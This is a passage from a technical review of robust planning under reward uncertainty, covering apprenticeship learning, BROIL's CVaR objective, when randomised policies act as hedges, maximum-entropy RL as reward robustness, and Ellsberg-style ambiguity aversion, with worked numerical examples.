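under the true reward, where ε is as small as the user likes. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, and with 1/ε² and 1/(1 − γ)². Unlike feature matching, the guarantee sets no upper limit.

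The left-hand side is an average over the random draw that selects a policy. The agent makes this draw at the start, and the policies in the mixture may behave very differently, but the guarantee holds only in expectation over the draw. Syed (2010) calls such mixtures unnatural for this reason in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee by itself, but a learner who does not know the reward weights cannot tell which one. In the example, this policy is A if R1 is the true reward and B if R2 is.

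Syed and Schapire compared feature matching with the game-playing learner in a simulator in which a car drives through traffic on a three-lane highway. The features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced this exactly, whereas the game-playing learner drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. It did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because the adversary could then have put all the weight on speed and the learner would have done worse than the expert. Another expert drove slowly and hit other cars on purpose. Feature matching copied this expert too, but the game-playing learner drove at medium speed with no collisions, as it did when it had no expert at all.

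### The linear-programming version

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* solves the same game in one step. Its method, LPAL, is the linear programme described in section 2, except that it maximises the smallest margin by which the learner's feature totals exceed the expert's. The programme also needs constraints that rule out impossible occupancies. For each state s these are

Σ u(s, a) over actions a = p₀(s) + γ Σ u(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) over all s′ and a′,

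where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left-hand side is the number of discounted visits to s. The right-hand side counts the visits that begin there and those that arrive from a previous step. Every non-negative u that meets these constraints is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ u(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

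In the robot mower example from the first section, with γ = 0.5, the constraint for the shed is wait + cross = 1 + 0.5 × wait. Occupancies of 2/3 for both actions satisfy it, since 4/3 = 1 + 1/3. Dividing the crossing occupancy, 2/3, by the total, 4/3, gives a crossing probability of one half at each step. The formula thus replaces that section's equivalent lottery, held once at the start, with a coin toss at every step. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* proves that for any mixture of policies, there is a stationary policy with the same expected return under every reward.

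LPAL was also much faster. On a 48 × 48 gridworld with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds, while three versions of the multiplicative-weights algorithm took between 1,128 and 2,321 seconds.

It did less well when the expert was poor. In another driving test, each expert was excellent on one feature and mediocre on the other two. Under randomly chosen weights, the expert who cared only about speed had an average return of 8.25. LPAL raised this to 8.84 and multiplicative weights to 9.83, although the two methods have the same guarantee. No policy could beat this expert on speed, so v* was 0. The linear programme could therefore return any policy that equalled the expert on speed and was no worse on the other features, even if a better one existed. Syed suspects that multiplicative weights does better because, under certain conditions, it improves the next-worst feature once the worst cannot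 improve further.

### Why BROIL does not use the worst case

Brown and colleagues object that a maximin planner gives full weight to a reward even if it completely contradicts the demonstrations. This can make a robot far too cautious to cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor, because the patch could be lava. They also argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task, and a maximin planner has no setting for adjusting it. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but an unknown pattern on the floor poses little risk to a robot vacuum cleaner. Even on the road, a car that plans only for improbable disasters may never merge onto a busy highway.

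Value at risk does have such a setting, the level α, and is defined as the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. As the first section showed, it does not depend on how bad the remaining outcomes are. It can also penalise hedging. In the two-reward example, A returns 1 with probability one half, so its value at risk is 1 at every level up to 0.5, and the same is true of B. The coin has a value at risk of only 0.5, because its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. A mixture of two equally good policies can therefore score worse than either. This cannot happen with CVaR, because a mixture always scores at least the weighted average of its parts.

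This behaviour also makes value at risk hard to optimise. Scores that dip between good policies can leave many separate peaks, so a planner cannot rely on small improvements to reach the highest. Brown and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They cite *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010), which found some forms of the problem efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. One of the easy cases is a normally distributed reward. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) explains that value at risk is then the mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation, which standard solvers can maximise. This simplification does not hold for distributions in general, and a sample from a reward posterior can have almost any shape.

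Ruan and colleagues nevertheless prefer value at risk, because it is easier to estimate. In their test, a decision maker saw 1,000 sampled rewards for each of two actions and had to choose the action with the better score. When the rewards had heavy tails, the decision maker was right more often with value at risk than with CVaR, and the gap widened as the tails grew heavier. CVaR depends on the few sampled rewards in the extreme tail, which vary a great deal from one sample to the next. A planner that uses CVaR therefore needs a large sample, especially when α is high.

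### BROIL's objective and linear programme

Let X be the return of a policy under a reward drawn from the posterior. BROIL maximises

λ E[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[X],

where the user chooses both α and a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this is the ordinary average, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts. X can also be the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward, the baseline regret, and this choice changes which policies count as cautious.

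With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, each reward is weighted by half its probability, plus ten times its probability if it is in the worst 5 per cent for the policy. Relative to its probability, a reward in this tail therefore counts 21 times as much as one outside it. Which rewards are in the tail depends on the policy. This reweighting links CVaR to theories of ambiguity in which the decision maker has a set of priors instead of one.

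To optimise this objective, Brown and colleagues use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR as a maximum over a threshold σ. Since the planner also maximises over policies, it can search for the best policy and the best threshold at the same time. For each sampled reward Rᵢ, with probability pᵢ, let zᵢ be the amount by which the return falls short of σ, or zero if it does not. The planner then chooses u, σ and the zᵢ to maximise

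λ Σ pᵢ (u · Rᵢ) + (1 − λ) [σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − u · Rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sampled reward,
- u ≥ 0 and the same constraints on occupancies as in LPAL.

Every expression here is linear, so an ordinary solver can find the optimum. The shortfalls reduce the objective, so the solver makes each zᵢ as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, σ − u · Rᵢ). (The standard form in the BROIL paper's appendix has a plus sign on the shortfall term. It has to be a minus, since otherwise the solver could increase the objective without limit by raising the zᵢ.) Dividing the occupancies in each state by their sum gives the policy, as before. The programme allows the policy to be random.

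The method works because a policy's u does not depend on the reward. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the same policy has different occupancies under different candidates, which makes the problem harder. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) surveys this harder problem with known rewards. Optimising value at risk is NP-hard in that setting, and nobody knows whether optimising CVaR is tractable. The paper also proves that, within a broad class of objectives, dynamic programming, the standard technique of solving a problem state by state, works only for the mean, the worst case and the best case.

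Brown and colleagues solved a gridworld with 3,600 states and uncertain rewards in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop, not counting the time taken to sample the rewards. Sampling them with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning requires solving a new planning problem for every proposed reward, which can be prohibitively slow in complex control tasks. The linear programme also needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes both requirements by improving a policy in small steps.

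### The two-reward example

Let a, b and c again be the probabilities of the three actions. The returns are a + 0.4c under R1 and b + 0.4c under R2. At α = 0.5 each pᵢ / (1 − α) equals 1, so the expression for CVaR becomes

σ − z₁ − z₂.

If σ is below both returns, both shortfalls are zero and the expression equals σ. If σ is between the two returns, raising it increases the shortfall on the lower return by the same amount, so the expression stays equal to the lower return. If σ is above both, raising it by 1 adds 2 to the total shortfall, so the expression falls. The maximum is therefore the lower of the two returns.

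As section 2 showed, the lower return is at most 0.5 − 0.1c. This bound equals the average return, so BROIL's objective cannot exceed it for any λ. The objective is therefore at most 0.5, which the fair coin achieves. For any λ below 1, no other policy achieves this, because reaching 0.5 requires c to be zero and the two returns to be equal. At λ = 1, every mixture of A and B reaches 0.5.

If the planner could choose only single actions, A and B would score 0.5λ and C would score 0.4. It would then choose C when λ was below 0.8, and A or B when λ was above 0.8. With randomised policies, λ has no such effect in this example. The coin has the same average return as A or B, so even a slight aversion to risk is enough to select it.

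### Replacing machine parts

In the first of Brown and colleagues' experiments, a factory has to decide when to replace machine parts. The model has four states, which represent a machine's age, and two actions, replacing parts and doing nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, and a machine is equally likely to start in any state. There are no demonstrations, so the planner works from a prior over costs. The cost of replacement is normally distributed. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution, with a low average but a small chance of a very high value, and this tail becomes longer as the machine ages.

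Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average in every state. As λ falls, the policy replaces parts some of the time. At λ = 0, it replaces them with some probability in states 2 and 3 and always in state 4, where the tail is longest.

The random choices in states 2 and 3 are hedges. The reward functions that make neglect ruinous are generally not the ones that make replacement unusually expensive. A factory that replaces parts half the time bears about half of each cost, so it is less exposed to either one being extreme. Brown and colleagues obtained a large improvement in CVaR for a small loss in expected return.

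The size of that improvement is less certain than it looks, because each policy's CVaR is an average over just 20 of the 2,000 rewards. The planner picks the policy that does best on the worst rewards in its sample, and that policy will usually do somewhat worse on new ones. Ruan and colleagues also note that averages over small samples tend to overstate how well the chosen plan will do.

### An ambiguous demonstration

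The other experiment uses a small gridworld with red and white cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The learner does not know the reward for either colour. It sees one demonstration, which reaches the exit over white cells only. This suggests that white is better than red and that leaving is good, but not how bad red is. This matters in the top right of the grid, where the demonstrator never went and the shortest way out crosses red cells.

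Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set α to 0.95, so CVaR covered the 100 worst. At λ = 1, the policy takes the short cut through the red cells. At λ = 0, the policy depends on whether the planner measures returns directly or relative to the demonstrator. With direct returns, it still takes a short cut, through the red cell on the far right, because white cells probably carry a penalty too and a long detour crosses many of them. With relative returns, it avoids red completely and starts to use the short cut only as λ rises.

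For comparison, Brown and colleagues ran LPAL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method from section 2. Both gave highly random policies. LPAL's policy avoided red but did not always reach the exit quickly. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes took the short cut and sometimes moved away from the exit.

This randomness comes from matching feature totals. Suppose a robot can leave by a route with 2 white cells or a route with 6, and the demonstrator crossed 3 on average. If we ignore discounting, neither route alone matches that average, but taking the second a quarter of the time does, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the demonstrator's totals and, among the policies that do so, selects the most random. The method is risk-neutral, so its randomness is not intended as a hedge.

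LPAL matches the expert's totals here because Brown and colleagues changed the method. The original requires the user to say which features are good. They wanted to assume no such knowledge, so they let the adversary choose weights of either sign. Syed had proved that only an exact match is safe in that case, because the adversary makes a feature bad if the learner collects more of it than the expert, and good if the learner collects less.

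LPAL's random route is therefore a kind of hedge against white cells being either undesirable or desirable. A demonstrator who heads for the exit makes it improbable that they are desirable, but LPAL can't take this into account. BROIL can, because it assigns a low posterior probability to rewards that conflict with the demonstration. The comparison is a fair test of a maximin planner with no prior knowledge, but it is less informative about LPAL's intended use, in which the sign of each feature is known.

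### What happens when the posterior is wrong

The gridworld experiment had no true reward. Brown and colleagues scored each policy under the 2,000 posterior samples, and report that BROIL did better than both alternatives in expected return and in CVaR. However, BROIL's linear programme maximises a combination of these two quantities on the same samples, so no other method could have scored higher on that combination. The experiment shows the size of the gap and what the policies look like. It cannot show whether BROIL would do well under the demonstrator's actual reward, and an error in the posterior would not have affected the scores.

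Such an error can undo the benefit of a hedge. Suppose the true reward in the two-reward example is one that the posterior left out, under which A and B both return −1 and C still returns 0.4. The coin has a better worst case than C under the posterior, 0.5 against 0.4, but it returns −1 under the true reward. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, since it protects only against the agent's uncertainty about the reward.

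The model of the demonstrator can also affect the policy. When Brown and colleagues set the confidence parameter β to 10, which allows for occasional mistakes, the direct-return policy at λ = 0 departed from the demonstration in one cell. With a much larger β, it followed the demonstration everywhere, and we can't tell from the demonstration alone which setting is right.

Ruan and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including BROIL, for taking the distribution of rewards as given. They plan for the worst distribution within a certain distance θ of the estimated one. The distance they use, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one would have to move the probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For a planner who cares about the average return, this amounts to subtracting a penalty:

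worst average return = average return under the estimate − θ ‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is a measure of the size of the occupancy measure. If distances between rewards are Euclidean, it is the square root of the sum of the squared occupancies. In the two-reward example, this is 1 for any single action and 0.71 for the fair coin. A planner with no interest in CVaR would then also toss the coin, for any θ up to about 0.14. Above that, it would sometimes take C as well. The penalty favours spreading the choice over several actions because an error in the estimated reward of any one of them then does less damage.

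Ruan and colleagues prove that, for value at risk, guarding against a wrong distribution is equivalent to trusting the estimate and planning at a different risk level, if the estimate belongs to a family of bell-shaped distributions that includes the normal. Their full method, which combines the average with value at risk, outperformed BROIL on the average and on value at risk at the 5, 10 and 15 per cent thresholds. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of measure, because their method optimises value at risk while BROIL optimises CVaR. The user has to choose θ, and the protection extends to the true reward only if θ is large enough to cover the error in the estimate.

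## When the best policy is a random one

BROIL's linear programme allows a randomised policy but does not require one. In the two-reward example it tosses a coin between A and B, and in the factory it randomises in two of the four states. The argument for choosing at random has four premises:

1. The planner judges a policy by its return under each candidate reward, averaged over any coin tosses.
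2. The planner combines these returns into a single score by a rule that is concave but not linear.
3. The policies that do well fail under different rewards.
4. No deterministic policy balances the rewards as well as a mixture does.

Given the first premise, a policy's score depends only on its list of returns, one for each reward, and mixing two policies averages their lists. A scoring rule is concave if the average of two lists always scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Maximin and CVaR are concave but not linear, so a mixture can score higher than either of its parts, as the coin does. The fourth premise is needed because a mixture can score higher than both its parts and still score lower than some other action.

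### Removing the premises

If the planner counts heads and tails as separate cases, contrary to the first premise, the coin's worst case is 0 and C is the better choice.

Suppose next that the scoring rule is linear, with weight w on the return under R1 and 1 − w on the return under R2. Then A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and every mixture scores in between. A mixture can tie with the better action, as the coin does when w is one half, but it cannot score higher. The same holds for any linear rule over any number of rewards.

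The third premise fails if one action is best under every reward. If A returns 1 under R1 and 0.6 under R2, while B returns 0.8 and 0.2, any probability given to B lowers the return under both rewards. Mixing can also fail to help when different actions are best under different rewards. Suppose A returns 1 and 0, as in the original example, and B returns 0.8 and 0.3. A is better under R1 and B is better under R2, but R2 is the worst case for both actions and for every mixture of them. A maximin planner therefore gains nothing by mixing A and B, and takes C, which returns 0.4.

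Raising C's return from 0.4 to 0.6 removes the fourth premise. C then has a better worst case than the coin, so the planner always takes it. The planner switches from the coin to C when C's return passes 0.5. If C is instead an uneven compromise that returns 0.7 under R1 and 0.45 under R2, its worst case is lower than the coin's, but a mixture of C and B does better than the coin. The best policy takes C with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and returns 0.56 under both rewards.

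A duality theorem in Grand-Clément's notes equates the highest worst-case return that any policy can guarantee with the best achievable return under the least favourable blend, or weighted average, of the rewards. A deterministic policy is therefore optimal for maximin exactly when it is the best policy for some blend of only those rewards that give it its lowest return. With C at 0.6, C passes this test because it has the same return under both rewards and is the best action for an equal blend of them. With C at 0.4, C fails because A or B returns at least 0.5 under every blend. A also fails, because its return is lowest under R2 alone, and B is the best action there.

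Economists meet the same condition when they decide where to try out a policy. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) choose an experimental site at random, with probabilities that nearly minimise the worst-case expected loss for the places the policy is meant to serve. Equal probabilities are usually not the best, because some sites resemble those places more than others do. A site that is the closest match to every one of them is like C at 0.6, and the solution gives it almost all of the probability.

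### The geometry of hedging

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Grand-Clément notes that its corners correspond to deterministic policies. In the two-reward example, it is a triangle with corners A, B and C.

If the objective is linear, points with the same score lie on a straight line, and higher scores lie on parallel lines further in one direction. The highest-scoring line that still touches the triangle meets it at a corner or along a whole edge, which includes two corners, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

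The maximin score looks more like a roof over the triangle. Its ridge runs from corner C to the midpoint of the edge between A and B, above the policies that give A and B equal probability. The ridge's height is C's return at corner C and 0.5 at the midpoint, which is the coin flip between A and B. The ridge therefore peaks at the coin flip if C returns 0.4 and at C if C returns 0.6. If C returns 0.5, the ridge is level and every policy along it is optimal.

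The same is true in larger problems. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure and BROIL's objective is concave in the returns, so the objective is also concave in the occupancy measure. It is piecewise linear, and its maximum may lie where linear pieces meet, far from any corner of the set of feasible occupancy measures.

### How much randomness is needed

How random the best policy has to be depends on how many rewards tie at the minimum. The maximin linear programme, with S states and N sampled rewards, maximises t subject to u · Rᵢ ≥ t for every reward. Suppose the solution reaches every state and K of the N rewards tie at the minimum.

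Each inequality becomes an equation with the help of a slack variable, xᵢ = u · Rᵢ − t, which cannot be negative. The programme then has S + N equations: one for each state, which balances the visits to it, and one for each reward. At a corner of the set of feasible solutions, the number of non-zero variables cannot exceed the number of equations. The non-zero variables are

- the occupancies of the actions in use,
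- the slacks of the N − K rewards that are not at the minimum,
- t, which counts even if it happens to be zero, because it may take either sign.

So

actions in use + (N − K) + 1 ≤ S + N,

which simplifies to

actions in use ≤ S + K − 1.

The policy must use at least one action in each state, so it uses at most K − 1 extra actions in total across all states. If the policy never reaches some states, their equations reduce to 0 = 0, and the same argument applies to the remaining states.

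In the two-reward example, S is 1 and K is 2, so a corner solution uses at most two actions. The coin uses two, and it has three non-zero variables (a, b and t), as many as there are equations. A corner solution can also use fewer actions than the bound allows. With C at 0.6, the solution uses only C, even though the two rewards tie. The bound doesn't cover optimal solutions that are not corners. With C at 0.5, for example, choosing each of the three actions with probability one third is optimal, but the only corners of the optimal set are C and the coin. A solver that moves from corner to corner will return one of these, while other solvers may return a mixture of the two.

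The count for BROIL is almost the same. Each reward now has a shortfall zᵢ and a slack xᵢ, which satisfy

zᵢ − xᵢ = σ − u · Rᵢ.

At a corner, at most one of the two variables for each reward is non-zero, and both are zero only if the return under that reward is exactly σ. K is now the number of rewards tied at this value-at-risk threshold instead of at the minimum. The other N − K rewards each account for one non-zero variable, and σ takes the place of t, so the bound is again K − 1 extra actions. At λ = 0, the factory's policy randomises in two states. If this policy is a corner solution, at least three of the 2,000 sampled cost functions must tie at the threshold.

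The bound can be tighter when rewards are weighted sums of k features. At most k + 1 of the equations for tied rewards are then independent, so a corner solution uses at most k extra actions, however many rewards tie. The gridworld of Brown and colleagues has two features, one for red cells and one for white, so a corner solution needs at most two extra actions in the whole grid. In a problem with thousands of states and a few features, the best cautious policy can therefore be deterministic in almost every state.

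Earlier work on constrained decision problems contains similar results. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* considers a planner who maximises the return under one reward while keeping the returns under M others above fixed levels. This planner needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. A maximin planner can treat one sampled reward as the objective and require the returns under the other N − 1 to reach the best worst case, so it needs at most N − 1 extra actions. Counting only the tied rewards lowers this bound to K − 1. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same kind of count for a single known reward function, with CVaR applied to the rewards the agent collects over the long run, and shows that the best policy randomises in at most one state.

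The agent can also make its random choice once, at the start. If we treat each deterministic policy as an action in a single-state problem, the same counting argument shows that a mixture of at most K of them is enough. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a similar result for long-run average costs, where it is optimal to draw once from at most r + 1 deterministic policies. Here r is the dimension of the space spanned by the binding constraints.

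### Rectangular uncertainty

All this assumes that a single unknown reward function applies to the whole run. Suppose instead that the reward for each action in each state can take its worst value independently of the others. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty rectangular. Since occupancies are never negative, the worst case then splits into separate parts:

min over R of Σ u(s, a) R(s, a) = Σ u(s, a) min R(s, a), with the sums over all states and actions.

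The right-hand side is the return under a single known reward, which gives each action in each state its lowest value. As with the per-step planner in section 2, the problem is then an ordinary decision process, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

Grand-Clément proves a matching result for uncertain transition probabilities. If an adversary can choose them separately for every state and action, a deterministic policy is optimal. If the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for the actions within it, the agent may have to randomise. In each state it needs at most d + 1 actions, where d is the dimension of the adversary's set of choices there. The two-reward example has this form because it has only one state. The blends of R1 and R2 form a line, so d is 1 and the same reasoning gives a limit of two actions, as the earlier count did.

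When one reward function applies everywhere, a gamble in one state can also make up for a loss in another. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0, so only the first action counts. The rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. In the first state, the better action earns 1 − t. In the second, the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that earns 2t − 1. The gamble's reward is highest when t is high, which is when the reward in the first state is lowest.

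If the agent always starts in the second state, it should never gamble, because it could lose 1. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should gamble half the time. Its expected return is then 0.25 for every t, whereas always gambling and never gambling both give 0 in the worst case. The best choice in the second state therefore depends on whether the agent might have started elsewhere, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a policy that is optimal from every starting point.

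Hedging is still possible under rectangular uncertainty if the planner measures returns relative to a baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows this with uncertain transition probabilities and a known reward. Its example has two possible sets of transition probabilities, and the agent must improve on a baseline policy already in use.

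| Option | First set | Second set | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Baseline policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 1 minus baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 minus baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With direct returns, a maximin planner takes action 2 and gains nothing by randomising. Subtracting the baseline gives the two actions the same returns as A and B. Choosing between them with a fair coin then guarantees an improvement of 0.5, while no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement. Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant factor limits how much a planner can lose by considering only deterministic policies.

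The hedge arises because the policy and the baseline face the same transition probabilities. An adversary that makes things worse for one may also make them worse for the other, so it cannot minimise the difference between them one piece at a time. The same can happen with uncertain rewards. Suppose the rewards for A and B can independently take any value between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. An agent that takes A with probability 0.6 could do 0.1 worse than the demonstrator on average, if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The agent can guarantee doing no worse on average only if it also chooses by tossing a fair coin.

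### Hedging without a coin

Grand-Clément points out that random policies can be hard to explain to the people who have to use them, for example when the actions are medical treatments. In some problems, the agent can get the same protection without randomising.

One way is for the agent to divide its time, as the trajectory-wide planner in section 2 does. This can work with discounting too. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B at every step, with a discount factor of 0.5 and without seeing any rewards. Tossing a fair coin each time gives an expected total of 1 under both R1 and R2. So does taking A once and B from then on, since the first step is worth 1 and all later steps together are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. The two plans have the same occupancy measure. However, to follow the deterministic plan, the agent has to keep track of whether it has made its first choice, so the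 plan is not a stationary policy.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin gives 5 under each reward. Alternating between A and B gives 5.26 under R1 and 4.74 under R2, because A comes first in each pair. Repeating the sequence A, B, B, A gives 5.03 and 4.97. For any discount factor of at least 0.5, some sequence matches the coin exactly. Below 0.5, the first step is worth more than all the others together, so no sequence can give the same total under both rewards. With a discount factor of 0.4, no deterministic plan guarantees more than 0.67, while the coin guarantees 0.83.

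Intermediate plans use some randomness and some variation over time. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* notes that a stationary random policy may have to randomise infinitely often. It constructs optimal policies that change over time, in which randomisation adds no more actions in total than there are constraints.

Section 1 showed that an agent that sees its rewards can do better than the coin, because it can infer from its first reward which candidate is true. Grand-Clément shows that this advantage disappears if the blends of R1 and R2 are also candidates. Under an equal blend, A and B both give a reward of 0.5 at every step, so the agent has nothing to learn. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can then guarantee more than the coin's total of 5.

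The agent can also avoid the coin by dividing the action itself. Suppose A and B are two projects that can share a budget. If each project's return is proportional to its share, an equal split returns 0.5 under both rewards, like C at 0.5. If returns diminish, the split is better than the coin. For example, if a share x returns √x, half the budget returns 0.71 whichever reward is true. The coin may be better if a project needs a large budget to work well. If a share x returns x², half the budget returns only 0.25, so the agent should put everything into one project chosen at random.

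### Randomness from entropy bonuses

Many reinforcement learning systems act at random for a different reason. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. In each state, the bonus is a coefficient times the entropy of the policy's choice, −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. For a single choice and a coefficient of 1, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

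This policy is random even when the agent is certain of the reward and has nothing to hedge against. If A returns 1 and B returns 0, it still takes B 27 per cent of the time. If the agent in the two-reward example applies the method to the mean reward, it takes A and B with probability 0.34 each and C with probability 0.31. Its worst-case return is 0.47, compared with 0.5 for the fair coin. It would choose the same probabilities if A and B each returned 0.5 for certain, because the method ignores where the candidate rewards disagree.

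*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) describes problems that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does solve. In one, a cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent follows the same policy on every attempt until it finds the cookie. If the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8, an agent that always looks there has a 0.2 chance of never finding it. The best fixed policy looks left two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine show that the best probability of looking in each jar is proportional to the square root of the chance that the cookie is there, and that maximum-entropy learning produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of that chance. The randomness makes up for the agent's lack of memory. An agent that remembered its first attempt would look left and then right, and would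 need only 1.2 attempts on average.

Their other problem is one of robustness to the reward. They prove that the objective with an entropy bonus equals a worst-case return over a particular set of rewards. For a single choice,

Σ π(a) r(a) + entropy of π = min over q of Σ π(a) [r(a) − log q(a)],

where q ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. One can think of q as an adversary's forecast of what the agent will do. The term −log q(a) is zero for an action that the adversary considers certain, and large for one that it considers unlikely. An unpredictable agent therefore earns more, and the most damaging forecast is the accurate one, q = π.

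In their example, one arm of a slot machine pays 2 and the other pays 1. If the agent always pulls the first arm, the adversary predicts this with certainty and the agent receives 2. If the agent pulls the first arm with probability 0.73, as maximum-entropy learning recommends, and the adversary forecasts this accurately, both arms are worth 2.31. The mixture is a hedge in the sense of the four premises, because each arm does badly when the adversary expects it and the mixture has a better worst case than either arm alone.

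However, the hedge only protects against the rewards in this set. With a finite number of actions, −log q(a) is never negative, so no reward in the set makes an action worse than the agent believed. The lava in section 2 was worse than the agent believed, so the hedge doesn't cover it. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) describes a set that also includes rewards somewhat lower than the original. The adversary can lower rewards only by a limited amount overall, but it can see which states the policy visits most and concentrate the reductions there.

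Eysenbach and Levine tested the 2019 result on ten slot machines with five arms each. Each arm's average payment came from a normal distribution, and the agent saw only a noisy payment from the arm it pulled. They scored each policy by its worst-case return over the set of rewards in their theorem. Maximum-entropy learning reached the best possible score. The comparison method, fictitious play, alternates between finding the best policy for the average of past rewards and finding the worst reward for the average of past policies. It failed when given only the payment from the chosen arm, but did about as well as maximum-entropy learning when given the payments from all five.

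The scoring favours maximum-entropy learning because, by the theorem, a policy's worst-case return over this set is its ordinary return plus its entropy, which is what the method maximises. The experiment shows that the method can optimise its own objective from noisy rewards, but not that the set contains the mistakes designers make. The same objection applies to the 2021 paper's reward test on four simulated control tasks. Maximum-entropy learning and ordinary reinforcement learning both achieved high ordinary returns, but only maximum-entropy learning did well under the worst reward in the set. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the set is not always simple and that users still have to choose the coefficient on the entropy bonus.

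## Ambiguity-averse decision rules and their counterparts in reward planning

A planner with a reward posterior faces the same kind of problem as a gambler who does not know the odds. The true reward function is the unknown state of the world, each policy is a bet, and the policy's return under a candidate reward is what the bet pays in that state. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for ranking such bets. Planning for the worst sampled reward is one of these rules, and BROIL is another, though less obviously.

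### Ellsberg's urns

Most of the rules respond to a challenge to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard theory of rational choice. Savage's axioms imply that a rational person chooses as if every event had a definite probability, and maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much that person values each outcome. The most relevant axiom here is the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them.

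In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described simple bets that lead many people to break Savage's axioms. Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A player wins $100 by drawing a ball of a stated colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but preferred to draw from Urn II for either colour. Preferring Urn II for red implies that the probability of drawing red from Urn I is below one half, while preferring it for black implies that the same probability is above one half, so no single probability fits both preferences.

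Another urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference requires

P(red) > P(black),

and the other requires

P(red) + P(yellow) < P(black) + P(yellow),

which is impossible. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle directly, because all that changes between the two pairs of bets is that both now pay out on yellow.

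Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but he reports that an almost identical experiment by John Chipman supported the main finding. Many people still prefer to bet on red from Urn II, where the odds are known, even when it contains only 49 red balls. Seeing one red and one black ball drawn from Urn I only slightly reduces their reluctance to bet on that urn. Ellsberg gave most weight to what people did after learning that their choices broke the axioms. Some changed their minds, but others kept to their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him.

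### Maximin, Hurwicz and Ellsberg's own rule

Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from 1950, does not use probabilities for the unknown state. If a policy returns xᵢ under candidate reward i, its score is

min xᵢ.

Wald stated the rule in terms of losses, choosing the decision whose largest expected loss is smallest. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) quote him as recommending the rule when a prior distribution does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter.

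Leonid Hurwicz's criterion, as Ellsberg describes it, is a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

η min xᵢ + (1 − η) max xᵢ,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses pessimism. At η = 1 it is maximin.

Neither rule explains the choices from the three-colour urn. Ellsberg points out that every bet pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so both rules rank all four equally. Minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available, does not explain them either. People usually recommend these rules for complete ignorance, but the player knows that a third of the balls are red.

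Ellsberg's own rule makes use of such knowledge. The player has a best estimate of the probabilities and also a set of other distributions that seem reasonable. Each bet scores

ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff over the set),

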